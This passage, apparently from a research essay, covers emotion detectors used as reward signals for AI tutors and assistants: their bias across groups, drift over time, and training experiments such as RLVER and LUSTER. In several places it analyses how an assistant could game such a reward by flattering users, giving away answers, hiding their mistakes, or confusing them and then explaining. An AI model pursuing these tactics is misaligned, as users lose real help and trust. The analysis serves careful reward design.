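- It had an AUC of 0.55 for students of one West African nationality, against 0.66 for students who named other backgrounds.
- The boredom detector had an AUC of 0.56 for students who described themselves as good learners and 0.74 for those who described themselves neutrally.
- The frustration detector had an AUC of 0.94 for students with a negative view of themselves as learners and 0.74 for those with a positive one.

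The groups are too small to support Nasiar and colleagues' conclusion that bias was greater across learner identities than across gender or race. There were 21 girls and 13 boys, and if observers watched them about as often as the other students, the gap of 0.10 in the confusion detector has a standard error of roughly 0.13. The 0.94 comes from ten students. Observers recorded frustration only 42 times among all 163 students they watched, so those ten probably account for two or three of those records.

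The paper sensibly treats gaps of 0.1 or more as signals to check in larger samples. Even if those gaps do not hold up, a student who feels bad at mathematics may show confusion differently from one who feels good at it, and developers cannot tell the two apart from a census form or an account profile.

### Detectors that age

A detector can also fail without leaving its original population, because the population, the software or both change. *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* distinguishes three kinds of change, where X is what the detector sees and Y is what it predicts:

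- In covariate shift, X changes but the relation of Y to X does not. Students might start to type on phones and write shorter replies, with each kind of reply still meaning what it did before.
- In label shift, Y becomes more or less common but looks the same when it occurs. Frustration might become rarer because the assistant has improved.
- In concept drift, the same X comes to mean a different Y. "ok" might turn from an acknowledgement into a sign of irritation.

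Label shift doesn't change how the detector ranks cases, but it does change how many of its alarms are correct. Concept drift is the most dangerous of the three because the relation the detector learned no longer holds.

In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues studied how detectors of "gaming the system" perform on data collected sixteen years apart. A student games the system by exploiting the tutor to get answers, for instance by asking for hints until it reveals the solution or by typing 1, 2, 3, 4 until something works. Gaming is a behaviour, not an emotion, but researchers build detectors for both from the same kind of logs. Levin and colleagues had 18,737 labelled clips from 2005 and labelled 594 new ones from 2021, all from the tutor now called MATHia. They trained four types of model and compared their AUCs.

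| Model | 2005 data, new students | 2021 data, new students | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The random forest was the best model in both years by the usual test, but it did no better than chance when trained on one year and tested on the other. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did worse than chance. Its AUC of 0.33 means that it gave a clip without gaming a higher gaming score than a clip with gaming about two times out of three. Only 31 of the new clips showed gaming, so the AUCs are uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, but that is far too little to explain the gap between XGBoost and the plain decision tree.

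Gaming made up 5.5% of clips in 2005 and 5.2% in 2021, so label shift can't be the cause. But the tutor had changed. In 2005 it counted any hint request on a first attempt as a wrong answer and lowered its estimate of the student's knowledge. By 2021 it did so only for the last hint, which reveals the answer, and it made students wait a few seconds between hints. The detectors used both the knowledge estimate and the timing of actions as inputs, so the same logged value no longer corresponded to the same behaviour. The more flexible models may have relied on finer details of these values than the decision tree did.

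A detector's link to learning can change from one year to the next. Bosch and colleagues give separate figures for the two school years in the study that compared ASSISTments detectors with standardised test scores. The correlation for engaged concentration was 0.449 in one year and 0.258 in the other. For boredom, it was −0.119 and then −0.280. The signs stayed the same, which is encouraging, but the sizes changed by a factor of about two. If the 1,393 students were divided fairly evenly between the years, the change for concentration is too large to put down to chance.

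Assistants change much more often than school software, and a developer who uses a detector as a reward causes some of the drift on purpose. The detector learned from replies to the old assistant. Once training has taught the assistant to apologise or end with a question, users will be replying to behaviour the detector has never been tested on. The developer would need new labels from users of the current model after each substantial round of training.

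### Languages, dialects and cultures

Most transfer tests in tutoring stayed within one country and one language, but researchers have now compared language models across many. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) had models choose emotion labels for texts in seven languages, and in one test it accepted the two most common human labels for each text as correct. The scores below are F1, averaged over the emotions.

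| Language | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-VL-72B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.625 | 0.693 | 0.668 |
| Arabic | 0.618 | 0.546 | 0.447 |
| Chinese | 0.608 | 0.604 | 0.505 |
| Japanese | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.391 |
| Spanish | 0.565 | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Hindi | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.413 |
| Swahili | 0.356 | 0.119 | 0.096 |

All three models did best in English and worst in Swahili. Only the smallest model's results fit the paper's conclusion that models favour Western languages. The other two scored higher in Chinese than in Spanish, and Claude did nearly as well in Arabic as in English. The amount of training text in each language may matter more than whether the culture is Western. Claude scored about three times as high in Swahili as the other two models, so newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

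A lower score on the Swahili texts doesn't by itself show that the model is at fault, because those texts may be harder to label. Comparing models with people can help show which is true. *HUME* (2025) gave people the same tasks as embedding models, which turn a text into numbers that a simple classifier can use. People scored 92.5% on Russian sentiment and 85.0% on Norwegian, well above the best models, so those texts contained information about sentiment that the models missed. On English-only tasks, people never beat the best model.

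*Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) reviews earlier work in which GPT-4's F1 for sentiment was about 84% in English but 67% in languages with little training data. It also cites evidence that large models perform differently on varieties of Bengali associated with different religious communities. Results for a whole language can hide such differences. A developer who tested the detector on "Bengali" would average over those communities, much as the pooled ASSISTments detector averaged over rural students.

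Telling the model where the user comes from may not solve this. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) had six language models interpret descriptions of emotional events while playing people from 15 countries. Overall accuracy was fairly stable, but while the models recognised joy and fear reliably, they found sadness too often and had trouble with shame, guilt and disgust. The writer's country affected the difficulty more than the country assigned to the model did, and matching the two helped only sometimes. So a model prompted to "read this as a Japanese user would mean it" still needs to be tested on Japanese users.

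A developer also can't safely pick a detector for another language by its results in English. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested models on emotional tasks in English and Chinese and found that many scored higher, relative to other models, in one language than in the other. On some of the tasks, even Kimi K2, from a Chinese company, did relatively better in English. Because the scores are relative, they show little about how much accuracy each model loses between languages.

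The evidence for speech is thinner. In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) asked 12 teenagers and 12 adults over 55 to express emotions deliberately in Danish and English, and found no significant differences by age or language. This is only slightly reassuring, because a comparison of two groups of 12 will more often than not miss a real difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. The speakers were also acting, and acted emotion can be very misleading, as the smiles of frustrated people show.

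*CO-VADA* (2025) cites work in which speech emotion detectors were more accurate for women than for men. It also lists many groups for whom speech recognition, which turns speech into text, makes more errors, including speakers of African American English, people with Scottish accents, children, and people with speech disorders. A voice assistant that looks for emotion in a transcript would pass those errors on to its emotion detector. The errors would also annoy these users, so the assistant may measure frustration least accurately in the people it frustrates most.

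### Measurement invariance

Accuracy in each group is useful, but it doesn't show what kind of error the detector makes there. Psychologists who compare test scores between groups ask for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the construct get the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Two equally frustrated students, one rural and one urban, should have the same chance of scoring 0.8.

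In the simplest model, a person's score is

S = a + bF + e,

where F is how frustrated the person is, a is the score of someone with no frustration, b is how much the score rises with frustration, and e is random error. Invariance requires a, b and the spread of e to be the same in every group. Each can fail separately, and the effects on a reward differ.

| What differs | Example | Effect on the reward |
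|---|---|---|
| The starting point, a | Curt typists score 0.1 higher at every level of frustration | The ranking of answers for one user stays the same, but the assistant looks worse on topics that curt typists ask about |
| The slope, b | One group complains so politely that its scores barely rise | That group's frustration hardly counts |
| The spread of e | Replies in one language are hard to read | The choice of answers for that group is closer to random |

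To check these, a developer needs a measure of F that doesn't come from the detector. For example, the developer could ask a random sample of users in each group how frustrated they were with the last answer. The developer can then fit the equation in each group and test whether the slopes match, then the starting points, then the errors. The slopes come first because a difference in starting points has no single size if the slopes differ. If the detector has several inputs, it is also worth checking whether the same inputs go with frustration in every group. In the ASSISTments study, the inputs that went with frustration apparently differed between groups.

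Self-reports must also be comparable across groups, which they may not be. If people in one country rarely admit to frustration with a helpful stranger, a detector that is equally accurate in every country will appear to overstate their frustration. Researchers can check for this by giving both groups the same clearly frustrating task, such as a form that deletes their answers, and comparing their reports. Observers' labels and later behaviour provide further checks, though each has faults.

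An invariant score can also imply different chances of frustration in different populations. The detector from the 1,000-message example would behave identically at the two ASSISTments schools, but a far larger share of its alarms would be correct at the school where frustration was more common. A developer who wanted a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of frustration at both schools would have to adjust the scores separately for each school, and they would then no longer be invariant. For a reward that compares answers to the same user, the invariant score is usually better.

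### What uneven accuracy does to a reward

Suppose the correlation between the emotion score and how much an answer benefits users is 0.5 in one group and 0.05 in another. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the average gain in benefit is the correlation times 1.77 standard deviations. That is 0.88 standard deviations for the first group and 0.09 for the second.

No practical amount of extra selection would make up the difference, because the chosen answer would have to score nearly 18 standard deviations above average to give the second group a gain of 0.88.

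The average gain would hide this difference between the groups, just as the pooled kappa did. If nine users in ten belong to the first group, the average gain is 0.80, and the developer would reasonably call the reward a success. The side effects could still be the same in both groups. If the score's correlation with flattery is 0.67 in both, as in the earlier example, everyone's answers become more flattering by 1.18 standard deviations, even though the second group gets almost none of the help that the first group does.

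The second group might do better than this under reinforcement learning, which trains one assistant for everyone. If clearer explanations score highly in the first group and also help the second, both groups will benefit. But where the second group needs something different, such as simpler English or examples from another school curriculum, the reward contains almost no information about that need. If the correlation in a group is negative, selecting by the score harms its users. At −0.1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers leaves them 0.18 standard deviations worse off than a random answer would. The XGBoost detector's reversal after sixteen years shows that a detector can rank new cases backwards while still performing excellently on its original data.

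A study with 100 conversations per group and a separate measure of benefit is large enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.05. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.34 to 0.63 and −0.15 to 0.24, which don't overlap. But the developer has to repeat the study for every language, dialect, age group and kind of task that might matter, and again after the assistant changes. Where that is too expensive, the developer can restrict the emotion reward to groups that have passed the test and train on other signals for everyone else.

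## Tutoring studies that link emotion to learning

Rewarding an AI when users' replies sound calm or pleased assumes that users who feel better have been better served. Tutoring researchers have tested this assumption by comparing students' emotions with how much they learned, and in some experiments they deliberately changed how students felt.

### Confusion, boredom and test scores

*Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) describes the study that drew attention to confusion as a possible good sign. In 2004, Craig and colleagues had observers record the states of 34 AutoTutor learners every five minutes, choosing from boredom, frustration, flow, confusion and "eureka" moments. Confusion was the only state whose frequency significantly predicted learning gains, and learners who were confused more often learned more. Later AutoTutor studies that measured emotion in other ways found the same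 positive correlation. A reward that treated confusion as a bad sign would have favored the learners who gained less.

One likely reason is that people have to notice a mistaken belief before they can correct it. Someone who thinks heavy objects fall faster will be confused by a simulation in which an elephant and a pebble land at the same time. In transcripts of human tutoring, VanLehn and colleagues found that students rarely learned a physics concept unless they got stuck first, regardless of what the tutor explained.

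Boredom looks much worse for learning than frustration. *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, a 2010 paper by Ryan Baker and colleagues, compared students in three learning environments. Bored students tended to stay bored, learned less and often began gaming the system, which means exploiting the software to get through problems without learning the material. Frustration passed more quickly and was less strongly linked to poor learning.

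Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2026), in *Emotions in Action*, summarise the evidence since then. Studies of engaged concentration have found positive associations with learning or none at all, while studies of boredom have mostly found negative ones. Studies of confusion have found both positive and negative associations. Most studies of frustration found no association, a few found a negative one, and in one game frustrated students did better. Frustration is the state a developer would most naturally penalise, but these findings give little support for penalising it in students.

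Even when an emotion correlates with lower scores across students, better teaching can produce more of it. Zambrano and colleagues cite work by Richey and colleagues, who combined confusion and frustration into a single state. Students who experienced more of this state scored lower on later tests. But it was also more common when students learned from erroneous examples, which are worked solutions containing mistakes, and those examples led to better test scores. Probably the weaker students were confused more often whatever they studied, while the erroneous examples made students in general work harder. A developer who penalised the state because of the negative correlation would train the assistant to avoid the better exercises.

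### What weak detectors can do with a year of data

The ASSISTments detectors are inaccurate at any single moment, but in the exam study by Zachary Pardos and colleagues, their averages correlated with standardised test scores at up to 0.45. In *Predicting College Enrollment from Student Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System*, San Pedro, Baker and colleagues ran the same detectors on the logs of 3,747 middle school students and looked up which of them later enrolled in college. Their model combined the detectors' output with each student's estimated knowledge, share of correct answers and amount of tutor use. It distinguished students who enrolled from those who did not 68.6% of the time.

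That figure is an A′ of 0.686, which measures how often the model can tell which student in a pair enrolled in college when only one of them did. It is not the share of students the model classified correctly. Guessing that every student enrolled would be right 58% of the time, because 58% of them did.

The table compares the averages that San Pedro and colleagues reported for the two groups. The last column is an estimate of the A′ each measure would reach alone, assuming normal distributions.

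| Average over a student's use of the tutor | Enrolled | Did not enrol | A′ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.483 | 0.382 | 0.66 |
| Engaged concentration | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.61 |
| Boredom | 0.278 | 0.287 | 0.56 |
| Confusion | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.55 |

Counting correct answers would have predicted enrolment nearly as well as the full model. The emotion scores do predict it several years ahead, which is remarkable for such weak detectors, but they add little to the data the tutor already had.

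Averaging explains how they can predict it at all. Suppose the boredom score on one problem correlates at only 0.2 with how bored a student usually is, and the errors on different problems are independent. Students in this study worked on an average of 132 problems, and the mean of 132 scores would correlate at 0.92 with a student's usual boredom.

Averaging also preserves the effects of everything else that is stable about a student, including the school. One of the three districts was urban, with many poor families and low test scores, and the other two were suburban and mostly middle class. The model had no variable for the district, so differences between districts may explain some of the link between boredom scores and college.

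A reward also has to indicate which of two answers bored a particular student less, whereas a year's average can only identify which students tend to be bored. Averaging over thousands of users who received each kind of answer would help, but not if the detector regularly classifies the short replies that follow a hint as boredom.

Another reason for caution is that boredom and confusion changed from negative to positive predictors of enrolment in the combined model. Taken alone, an increase of one standard deviation in boredom multiplied the odds of enrolling by 0.82, and the same increase in confusion multiplied them by 0.83. Once the model accounted for knowledge, correct answers, carelessness and use of the tutor, the figures became 1.18 and 1.24. San Pedro and colleagues suggest that the remaining bored students found the work too easy and the remaining confused ones had resolved their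 confusion.

That may be right, but carelessness also changed sign, from 1.61 to 0.32. Signs often flip when a model contains several variables that measure nearly the same thing, as knowledge, correct answers and carelessness do here. Either way, a developer can't use the model to decide whether to reward or penalise boredom.

### Experiments that confused students on purpose

Correlations don't show whether confusion causes learning or merely accompanies difficult material. In *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of tutors that respond to emotion, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues describe two experiments from 2014 that tested this with 63 and 76 learners. Each learner discussed scientific studies with two animated characters, an expert tutor and a fellow student, and had to find flaws in the studies' design, such as a missing control group.

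In some discussions the two characters contradicted each other, and at least one of them was wrong. They then asked the learner who was right. The characters corrected all the false information before the end, and in some cases the learner also read a short text that helped resolve the contradiction.

The contradictions confused people, but made no difference to learning when a learner was not confused. Learners who were confused scored substantially higher on later tests than they did after discussions without contradictions, including on tests where they had to find flaws in very different studies.

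The design gives stronger evidence than a correlation but weaker evidence than it appears to, because the researchers controlled when the characters contradicted each other but not whether learners became confused. Learners who became confused had at least noticed the disagreement, so they may have been paying more attention. Attentive learners could have gained more from the corrected explanation even without feeling confused. D'Mello and Graesser themselves credit the mental work of resolving the confusion, rather than the feeling.

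Lehman and colleagues found a similar result with a second method, in which a tutor told some learners that their correct answers were wrong. These learners reported more confusion, took longer over their next responses and spent more time on an explanatory text. They learned more than learners who received accurate feedback, but again only if they said the feedback had confused them.

A detector might easily have missed the confusion in the contradiction experiments. Learners were reluctant to admit to it, and the researchers often had to infer it from the learners' answers to questions asked right after a contradiction. In an analysis of 1,167 student responses to AutoTutor, D'Mello and Graesser found only one that named an emotion ("I'm confused").

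Students' own judgements of a class can also mislead. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues reported an experiment in introductory physics classes at Harvard. They randomly assigned students to either a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or an active class in which students worked through problems themselves. Both classes used the same content and handouts. Students in the active class scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less. The researchers thought that students mistook the extra effort for a sign of poor learning. Ratings collected from those students after class would have favoured the lecture.

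Feeling better and learning more do sometimes go together. Strain and D'Mello asked 93 people to study the US Constitution in a 45-minute online session. One group imagined they were applying for a job as a copy-editor at a law firm and were checking the document for errors. A second group looked for errors without the story, and a third just studied. The people with the story reported more positive feelings and less confusion and frustration than those who only looked for errors, and they learned significantly more. A follow-up with 138 people found benefits for feelings and learning too.

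Reading the Constitution is dull, so making it more interesting probably kept people working at it. The tasks involving flawed studies and physics problems required people to change their minds or struggle with something difficult, and a more pleasant session might have let them avoid that. Users will bring both kinds of task to an assistant that answers homework questions, often in one conversation.

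### Why the sign depends on what happens next

Confusion helps students learn when they resolve it. D'Mello and Graesser describe an experiment in which people studied how devices such as doorbells and toasters work, then tried to explain a breakdown, such as a doorbell that makes only a short ding when pressed. They watched videos of their own faces and rated their confusion second by second. In one group, confusion rose to a peak, stayed there and then fell as participants partly worked out the problem, while in the other it kept slowly rising. The first group did significantly better on a comprehension test.

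Some invented numbers show what this means for a reward. Suppose that resolved confusion adds 4 points to a student's next test score and unresolved confusion takes off 6. If a share q of confused students resolve it, the average effect is

4q − 6(1 − q) = 10q − 6.

Confusion has a positive average effect only if q, the share of confused students who resolve their confusion, is above 0.6. It adds an average of 2 points in a class where q is 0.8 and subtracts 2 where q is 0.4. A detector that recognised confusion perfectly would give the same score in both classes.

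The developer could wait to see whether the confusion passes, but it is hard to know how long. *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions*, by Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, estimated how long affective states last in 122 players of Crystal Island. A state's half-life is the time after which half of its episodes have ended. Confusion was the shortest-lived state and boredom the longest. Boredom's half-life was 93 seconds with detectors trained on self-reports, but 319 seconds with detectors trained on observers' labels. If episodes end at a constant rate, 11% of bored students will still be bored after five minutes by the first estimate and 52% by the second.

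A student may stop being confused because they understand the material or because they have given up. D'Mello and Graesser found that AutoTutor learners moved from confusion either back to engagement or on to frustration, and from frustration to boredom. Students in either case might type "ok thank you!", so that message alone would not distinguish them.

Students' actions could help distinguish confusion from frustration. In *Emotions in Action*, Zambrano and colleagues examined what Crystal Island players did while confused or frustrated. Confused students who used the game's worksheet to organise their findings tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.27 (Kendall's τ, which compares rankings). Frustrated students who wandered outdoors tended to learn less, with a correlation of −0.26.

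These results are tentative because none of the 175 correlations remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Nineteen were significant before the correction, more than the 4 to 15 that their simulation suggested chance would produce. Some of the links are probably real, but nobody can tell which. Rushing through text while confused was also correlated with more learning. The researchers explain this as skimming for a needed fact, but they could have explained the opposite result equally well.

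If an assistant is rewarded for *resolved* confusion, it could earn the reward by confusing users and then explaining itself, while an answer that was clear from the start would earn nothing. Ferreira and Lefèvre's formula avoids this problem. Suppose their rating ψ falls from 0.5 to −0.5 when the user becomes confused and returns to 0.5 after an explanation. With γ at 0.95, the two bonuses are −0.975 and 0.975. Discounting the second gives a total of −0.975 + 0.95 × 0.975 ≈ −0.049, the same total the assistant would have received if ψ had stayed at 0.5 for both turns. The formula therefore neither rewards nor punishes confusion that is later resolved, so a separate measure of learning has to determine whether the confusion was worthwhile.

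### Trials of tutors that responded to emotion

*A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* (D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser, 2011) reports the best-known trial, which compared Affective AutoTutor with the ordinary version. The affective tutor's detector combined the conversation, posture and facial features to classify the learner as bored, confused, frustrated or neutral. It was right about half the time, compared with 25% by chance.

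When the detector reported boredom, the tutor might say, "This stuff can be kind of dull sometimes," and offer to help the student get through it. It always blamed the emotion on the material or itself, never on the student. The hints, prompts and explanations were the same in both versions.

The researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to one version or the other for two 30-minute sessions on different topics in computer literacy. They split the learners at the median pretest score.

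| Learners | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Less prior knowledge | No benefit | Learned more with the affective tutor (d = 0.71) |
| More prior knowledge | Learned less with the affective tutor | No benefit |

Here d is the difference between the two versions, measured in standard deviations. The less knowledgeable learners also did better with the affective tutor on related topics that neither version had taught. An effect of 0.71 is large, but if the 42 or so less knowledgeable learners were split evenly between the versions, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.3. The effect is also the only clearly favourable result among four comparisons.

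D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser conclude that a tutor should not offer support until students need it. A much simpler tutor could also have produced their result by giving a test at the start and encouraging the weaker students after half an hour. The trial doesn't show whether the detector contributed anything more, because no group received the same encouragement at random moments.

D'Mello and Graesser also found that learners rated both tutors as more humanlike in the second session than in the first. The increase was larger for the affective version, and the ratings strongly predicted learning. D'Mello and colleagues add that the ratings were related to the quality of the tutor's feedback. A student who gets better feedback may both learn more and find the tutor more human, so the correlation does not show that making a tutor seem human improves learning.

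In a 2011 trial of ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor, Forbes-Riley and Litman compared three versions. The first detected uncertainty from the student's voice, words and place in the dialogue, and gave an extra explanation or follow-up questions when an answer was correct but uncertain. The second gave the same extra teaching at random, and the third gave none. The 72 students learned slightly more with the version that used the detector, but the difference was not significant. The detector missed many cases of uncertainty, so the tutor had fewer chances to help. Students who received more of the adaptive responses learned more, though this is only a correlation.

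A later trial also tested responses to disengagement. In *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014) assigned 67 college students to a version of the tutor that ignored emotion, one that responded to disengagement, or one that responded to both disengagement and uncertainty. Disengaged students got a progress chart and a short tip if they answered correctly, or a tip and an easier question if they answered wrongly. The table gives the average learning gain, measured as a percentage of the largest improvement possible.

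| Version | All students | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored emotion | 46.6 | 38.7 | 54.6 |
| Responded to disengagement | 51.4 | 62.2 | 40.6 |
| Responded to both | 53.2 | 58.8 | 47.5 |

The differences across all students were not significant (p = 0.62), but the effect differed significantly between men and women (p = 0.02). Men learned more when the tutor responded to disengagement, while women's scores fell, though not significantly. Responding to uncertainty as well made no clear difference for either group.

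Litman and Forbes-Riley suggest that tutors might need to adapt differently to men and women. Their earlier experiment, in which a hidden person detected students' uncertainty, found the reverse pattern, and one way of responding to uncertainty helped only women. That experiment used a different response, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the later trial had only 7 to 11 men in each group, so I would want a replication before designing a tutor to adapt to gender. The overall result is also inconclusive. The gain from responding to disengagement was 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −8 to 18, so the true effect could be a useful benefit or a real harm.

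D'Mello and colleagues review several other trials, including these three:

| What the tutor did | People | Main result | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GazeTutor told students to pay attention when their eyes wandered, and repeated what they had missed | 48 | Better answers to questions requiring deep reasoning | No effect on reported motivation or engagement |
| A learning companion mirrored children's expressions and encouraged them | 61 | No significant effect on perseverance, frustration or motivation | Possibly less frustration among girls who received both |
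| An agent in the algebra tutor Aplusix sent motivational messages when it inferred that students were struggling | 80 | No benefit for learning | Students preferred the version with the agent |

GazeTutor improved learning but did not make students feel more engaged. A reward based on how students felt would have ranked it below the Aplusix agent, which pleased students without improving their learning. GazeTutor's effect also depended on scholastic aptitude. High-aptitude students learned considerably more with it than without it, and low-aptitude students learned somewhat less.

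D'Mello and colleagues note that the effects almost always varied with characteristics such as gender, knowledge or aptitude, and conclude that tutors should adapt more closely to each learner. They may well be right, but small trials with weak overall effects also produce subgroup differences by chance, and researchers who find no overall effect are more likely to look for such differences.

Ryan Baker and colleagues added a cartoon dog, Scooter the Tutor, to a mathematics tutor to discourage students from gaming the system. Scooter responded to behaviour rather than emotion. When a detector found that a student was gaming, Scooter looked displeased and gave the student extra exercises on the material they had skipped. In a 2006 classroom trial, students with Scooter gamed less. Those who received many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming students usually do, although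 the researchers did not assign the exercises at random. Rewarding the tutor for pleasant reactions from students could easily have removed both the displeased face and the exercises.

### Acting on a detector and training on it

Most of these tutors used a detector to choose a cheap response, and even an inaccurate detector can be useful for that. Take the earlier example of a detector that flags 130 of 1,000 replies, 35 of them correctly and 95 wrongly. Suppose the tutor offers a worked example whenever it flags a reply. If the offer is worth b to a frustrated student and costs a calm one c, the total benefit is

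35b − 95c,

which is positive as long as c is less than about 0.37b. A calm student can decline an example in a second or two, so the offer is probably worthwhile despite the false alarms.

The false-alarm rate should also hold until the students or the software change, because nothing trains the tutor to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Training on the score could change even the parts of the teaching that Affective AutoTutor's designers did not change. In AutoTutor's logs, D'Mello and Graesser found that confusion was more common after negative feedback, and more common after vague hints than after explanations. An assistant rewarded for reducing confusion could therefore learn to give away answers and stop telling students that they are wrong. It could give the student with the number sequence the next number straight away, or say that a wrong guess was nearly right, and in either case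 the student would probably reply more calmly.

Even simple responses can do harm. Encouragement reduced learning for the more knowledgeable AutoTutor students in their first session. D'Mello and colleagues also cite Durik and Harackiewicz, who told students how mathematics was relevant to their lives. This made students with low competence value the subject less, apparently because they found the message threatening. A tutor that correctly detected their boredom could still have made things worse with the wrong response.

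A developer can catch such problems with a randomised trial because the tutor has only a few responses to test. The trial should include a group that gets the same responses at random times, as in the 2011 ITSPOKE study, to show whether the detector helps. An assistant trained with reinforcement learning keeps developing new behaviour, so a trial of one version may not apply to the next.

A developer could also combine the two uses. The detector could determine when the assistant offers help, and the developer could train the assistant to choose between a hint, an example and an explanation by rewarding it when the student later continues a new sequence unaided. A false alarm would then waste a little of the student's time, but the assistant would not be rewarded for making the student sound calm.

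## Training experiments that reward emotion

Affective AutoTutor's designers wrote its responses to emotion by hand. Other researchers have used emotion as a reward so that systems learn their responses through training. The first experiments used real people's reactions, but most of the recent ones simulate users with language models.

### Rewards read from people's replies

In *Exploring Implicit Feedback for Open Domain Conversation Generation*, Wei-Nan Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a system with a reward based on the stance, sentiment and emotion in the reply to each utterance. The system scored better than one trained only to imitate dialogue, in both human and automatic evaluations. But it was trained on simulated conversations, so no real users reacted to its utterances during training.

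Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) calculated rewards from real users' reactions in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Over several months, people chatted with more than 40 dialogue models on the researchers' website. The researchers calculated rewards for positive sentiment, shifts from negative to positive sentiment, longer conversations and the number of words people typed. Because they stored the chats, they could also calculate new rewards from them later.

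The researchers wanted to test each model before anyone talked to it, so it had to learn from stored chats alone. This is difficult with their method, Q-learning. It estimates the future reward of each possible next word and chooses the word with the highest estimate. Their models chose among 20,000 words. If all of these were equally good and the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would be about four standard deviations too high. A model that learns only from stored chats can't correct this error by trying the word in a conversation, as a model that talks to people can.

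Jaques and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They calculated each estimate several times with random parts of the network switched off and kept the lowest. They also subtracted a KL penalty, so that the model maximised

expected reward/c − KL divergence from the original model,

where a larger c keeps the model closer to where it started. In live conversations, the resulting models did significantly better than models trained with earlier methods for stored data. This is good evidence for the algorithm. It is weaker evidence for sentiment as a reward, because a better algorithm would also help with a poor reward.

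Two other systems linked the emotional signal to a more objective measure. In one of them, *NARLE* (2021), Zhou, Deshmukh and colleagues used customers' emotions to train the part of an email assistant that classifies what a customer wants. The reward improved performance by up to 43% on two classification problems. Each message had a correct category, so the researchers could check whether the emotional reward had made the assistant more accurate.

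*Global Reward to Local Rewards* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents GELI, a method that uses a listener's facial expressions to divide their single end-of-conversation rating among the turns. If someone rates a three-turn conversation 6 and smiles only after the second turn, GELI might assign the turns 1, 4 and 1. The researchers trained a reward model on these per-turn scores and used it to train a language model, which human raters preferred to the baselines on several conversational measures. Misreading a facial expression mostly moves credit between turns, since the person's own rating fixes the total.

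Another early system, described in *Generating Empathetic Responses by Looking Ahead the User's Sentiment* (2019), used the predicted sentiment of the user's next message as the reward instead of waiting for the real reaction. In one example, the trained model replies "Oh wow! I bet you were scared", while a comparison model replies "That sounds like a lot of fun!" Predicting reactions has since become the more common approach, though some researchers still train on real replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* uses follow-up messages from WildChat to rewrite answers that users found unsatisfactory, which preserves what the user asked for as well as whether they were annoyed.

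### A simulated user with an emotion score

Real users can't react to thousands of new answers overnight, but a language model playing the user can. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, describe a system built at Tencent in which a simulated user supplies both the conversation and the reward. It works as follows:

1. A profile gives the user a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden wish that the assistant can't see, such as wanting sincere praise for something they did.
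2. The assistant, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, replies to the user's first message.
3. DeepSeek-V3, which plays the user, reasons about how the reply made the character feel, changes an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the character's next message.
4. The conversation continues until it reaches a turn limit, the character's emotional goal is met or the score falls to 0.
5. The final emotion score, divided by 100, is the reward. A conversation that ends at 85 earns 0.85.

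The researchers wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing. They compared two standard training algorithms. PPO limits the size of each update to the model, while GRPO scores several attempts at the same scenario against their average. They also tested versions of the model that had to write out their reasoning before each reply.

| Model | Emotional support score | Conversations ending below 10 | Everyday chat score |
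|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no written reasoning | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, with written reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, with written reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 |

These are large gains for a small model, and some of them carried over to everyday chat. The assistant also praised users more and used more of what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy", while still rarely giving advice. They describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But that category includes agreeing with the user's view by sharing a similar experience, so the increase could reflect more understanding, more agreement, or both.

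Whether agreement improves a simulated user's emotion depends on that user's hidden wish. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the assistant to say so. Their emotion rises when the assistant does this, regardless of what happened in the story. In another 66 scenarios the user wants help with self-reflection, and in 66 more a critical analysis of the problem, so agreeing with everyone is not the best strategy. The assistant has to work out what each user wants and provide it, a skill that is useful for both supporting users and flattering them.

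### The emotion advantage

A final score of 30 may reflect a bad assistant or a user who was miserable from the start. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, remove the user's starting mood by comparing several answers to the same message. Their system, LUSTER, helps people find and book places such as hotels. It writes several replies, and a simulated user reacts to each with one of seven states, including satisfied, dissatisfied and abusive. A positive state counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward, which they call the emotion advantage, is

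(value of this reaction − average value)/standard deviation of the values.

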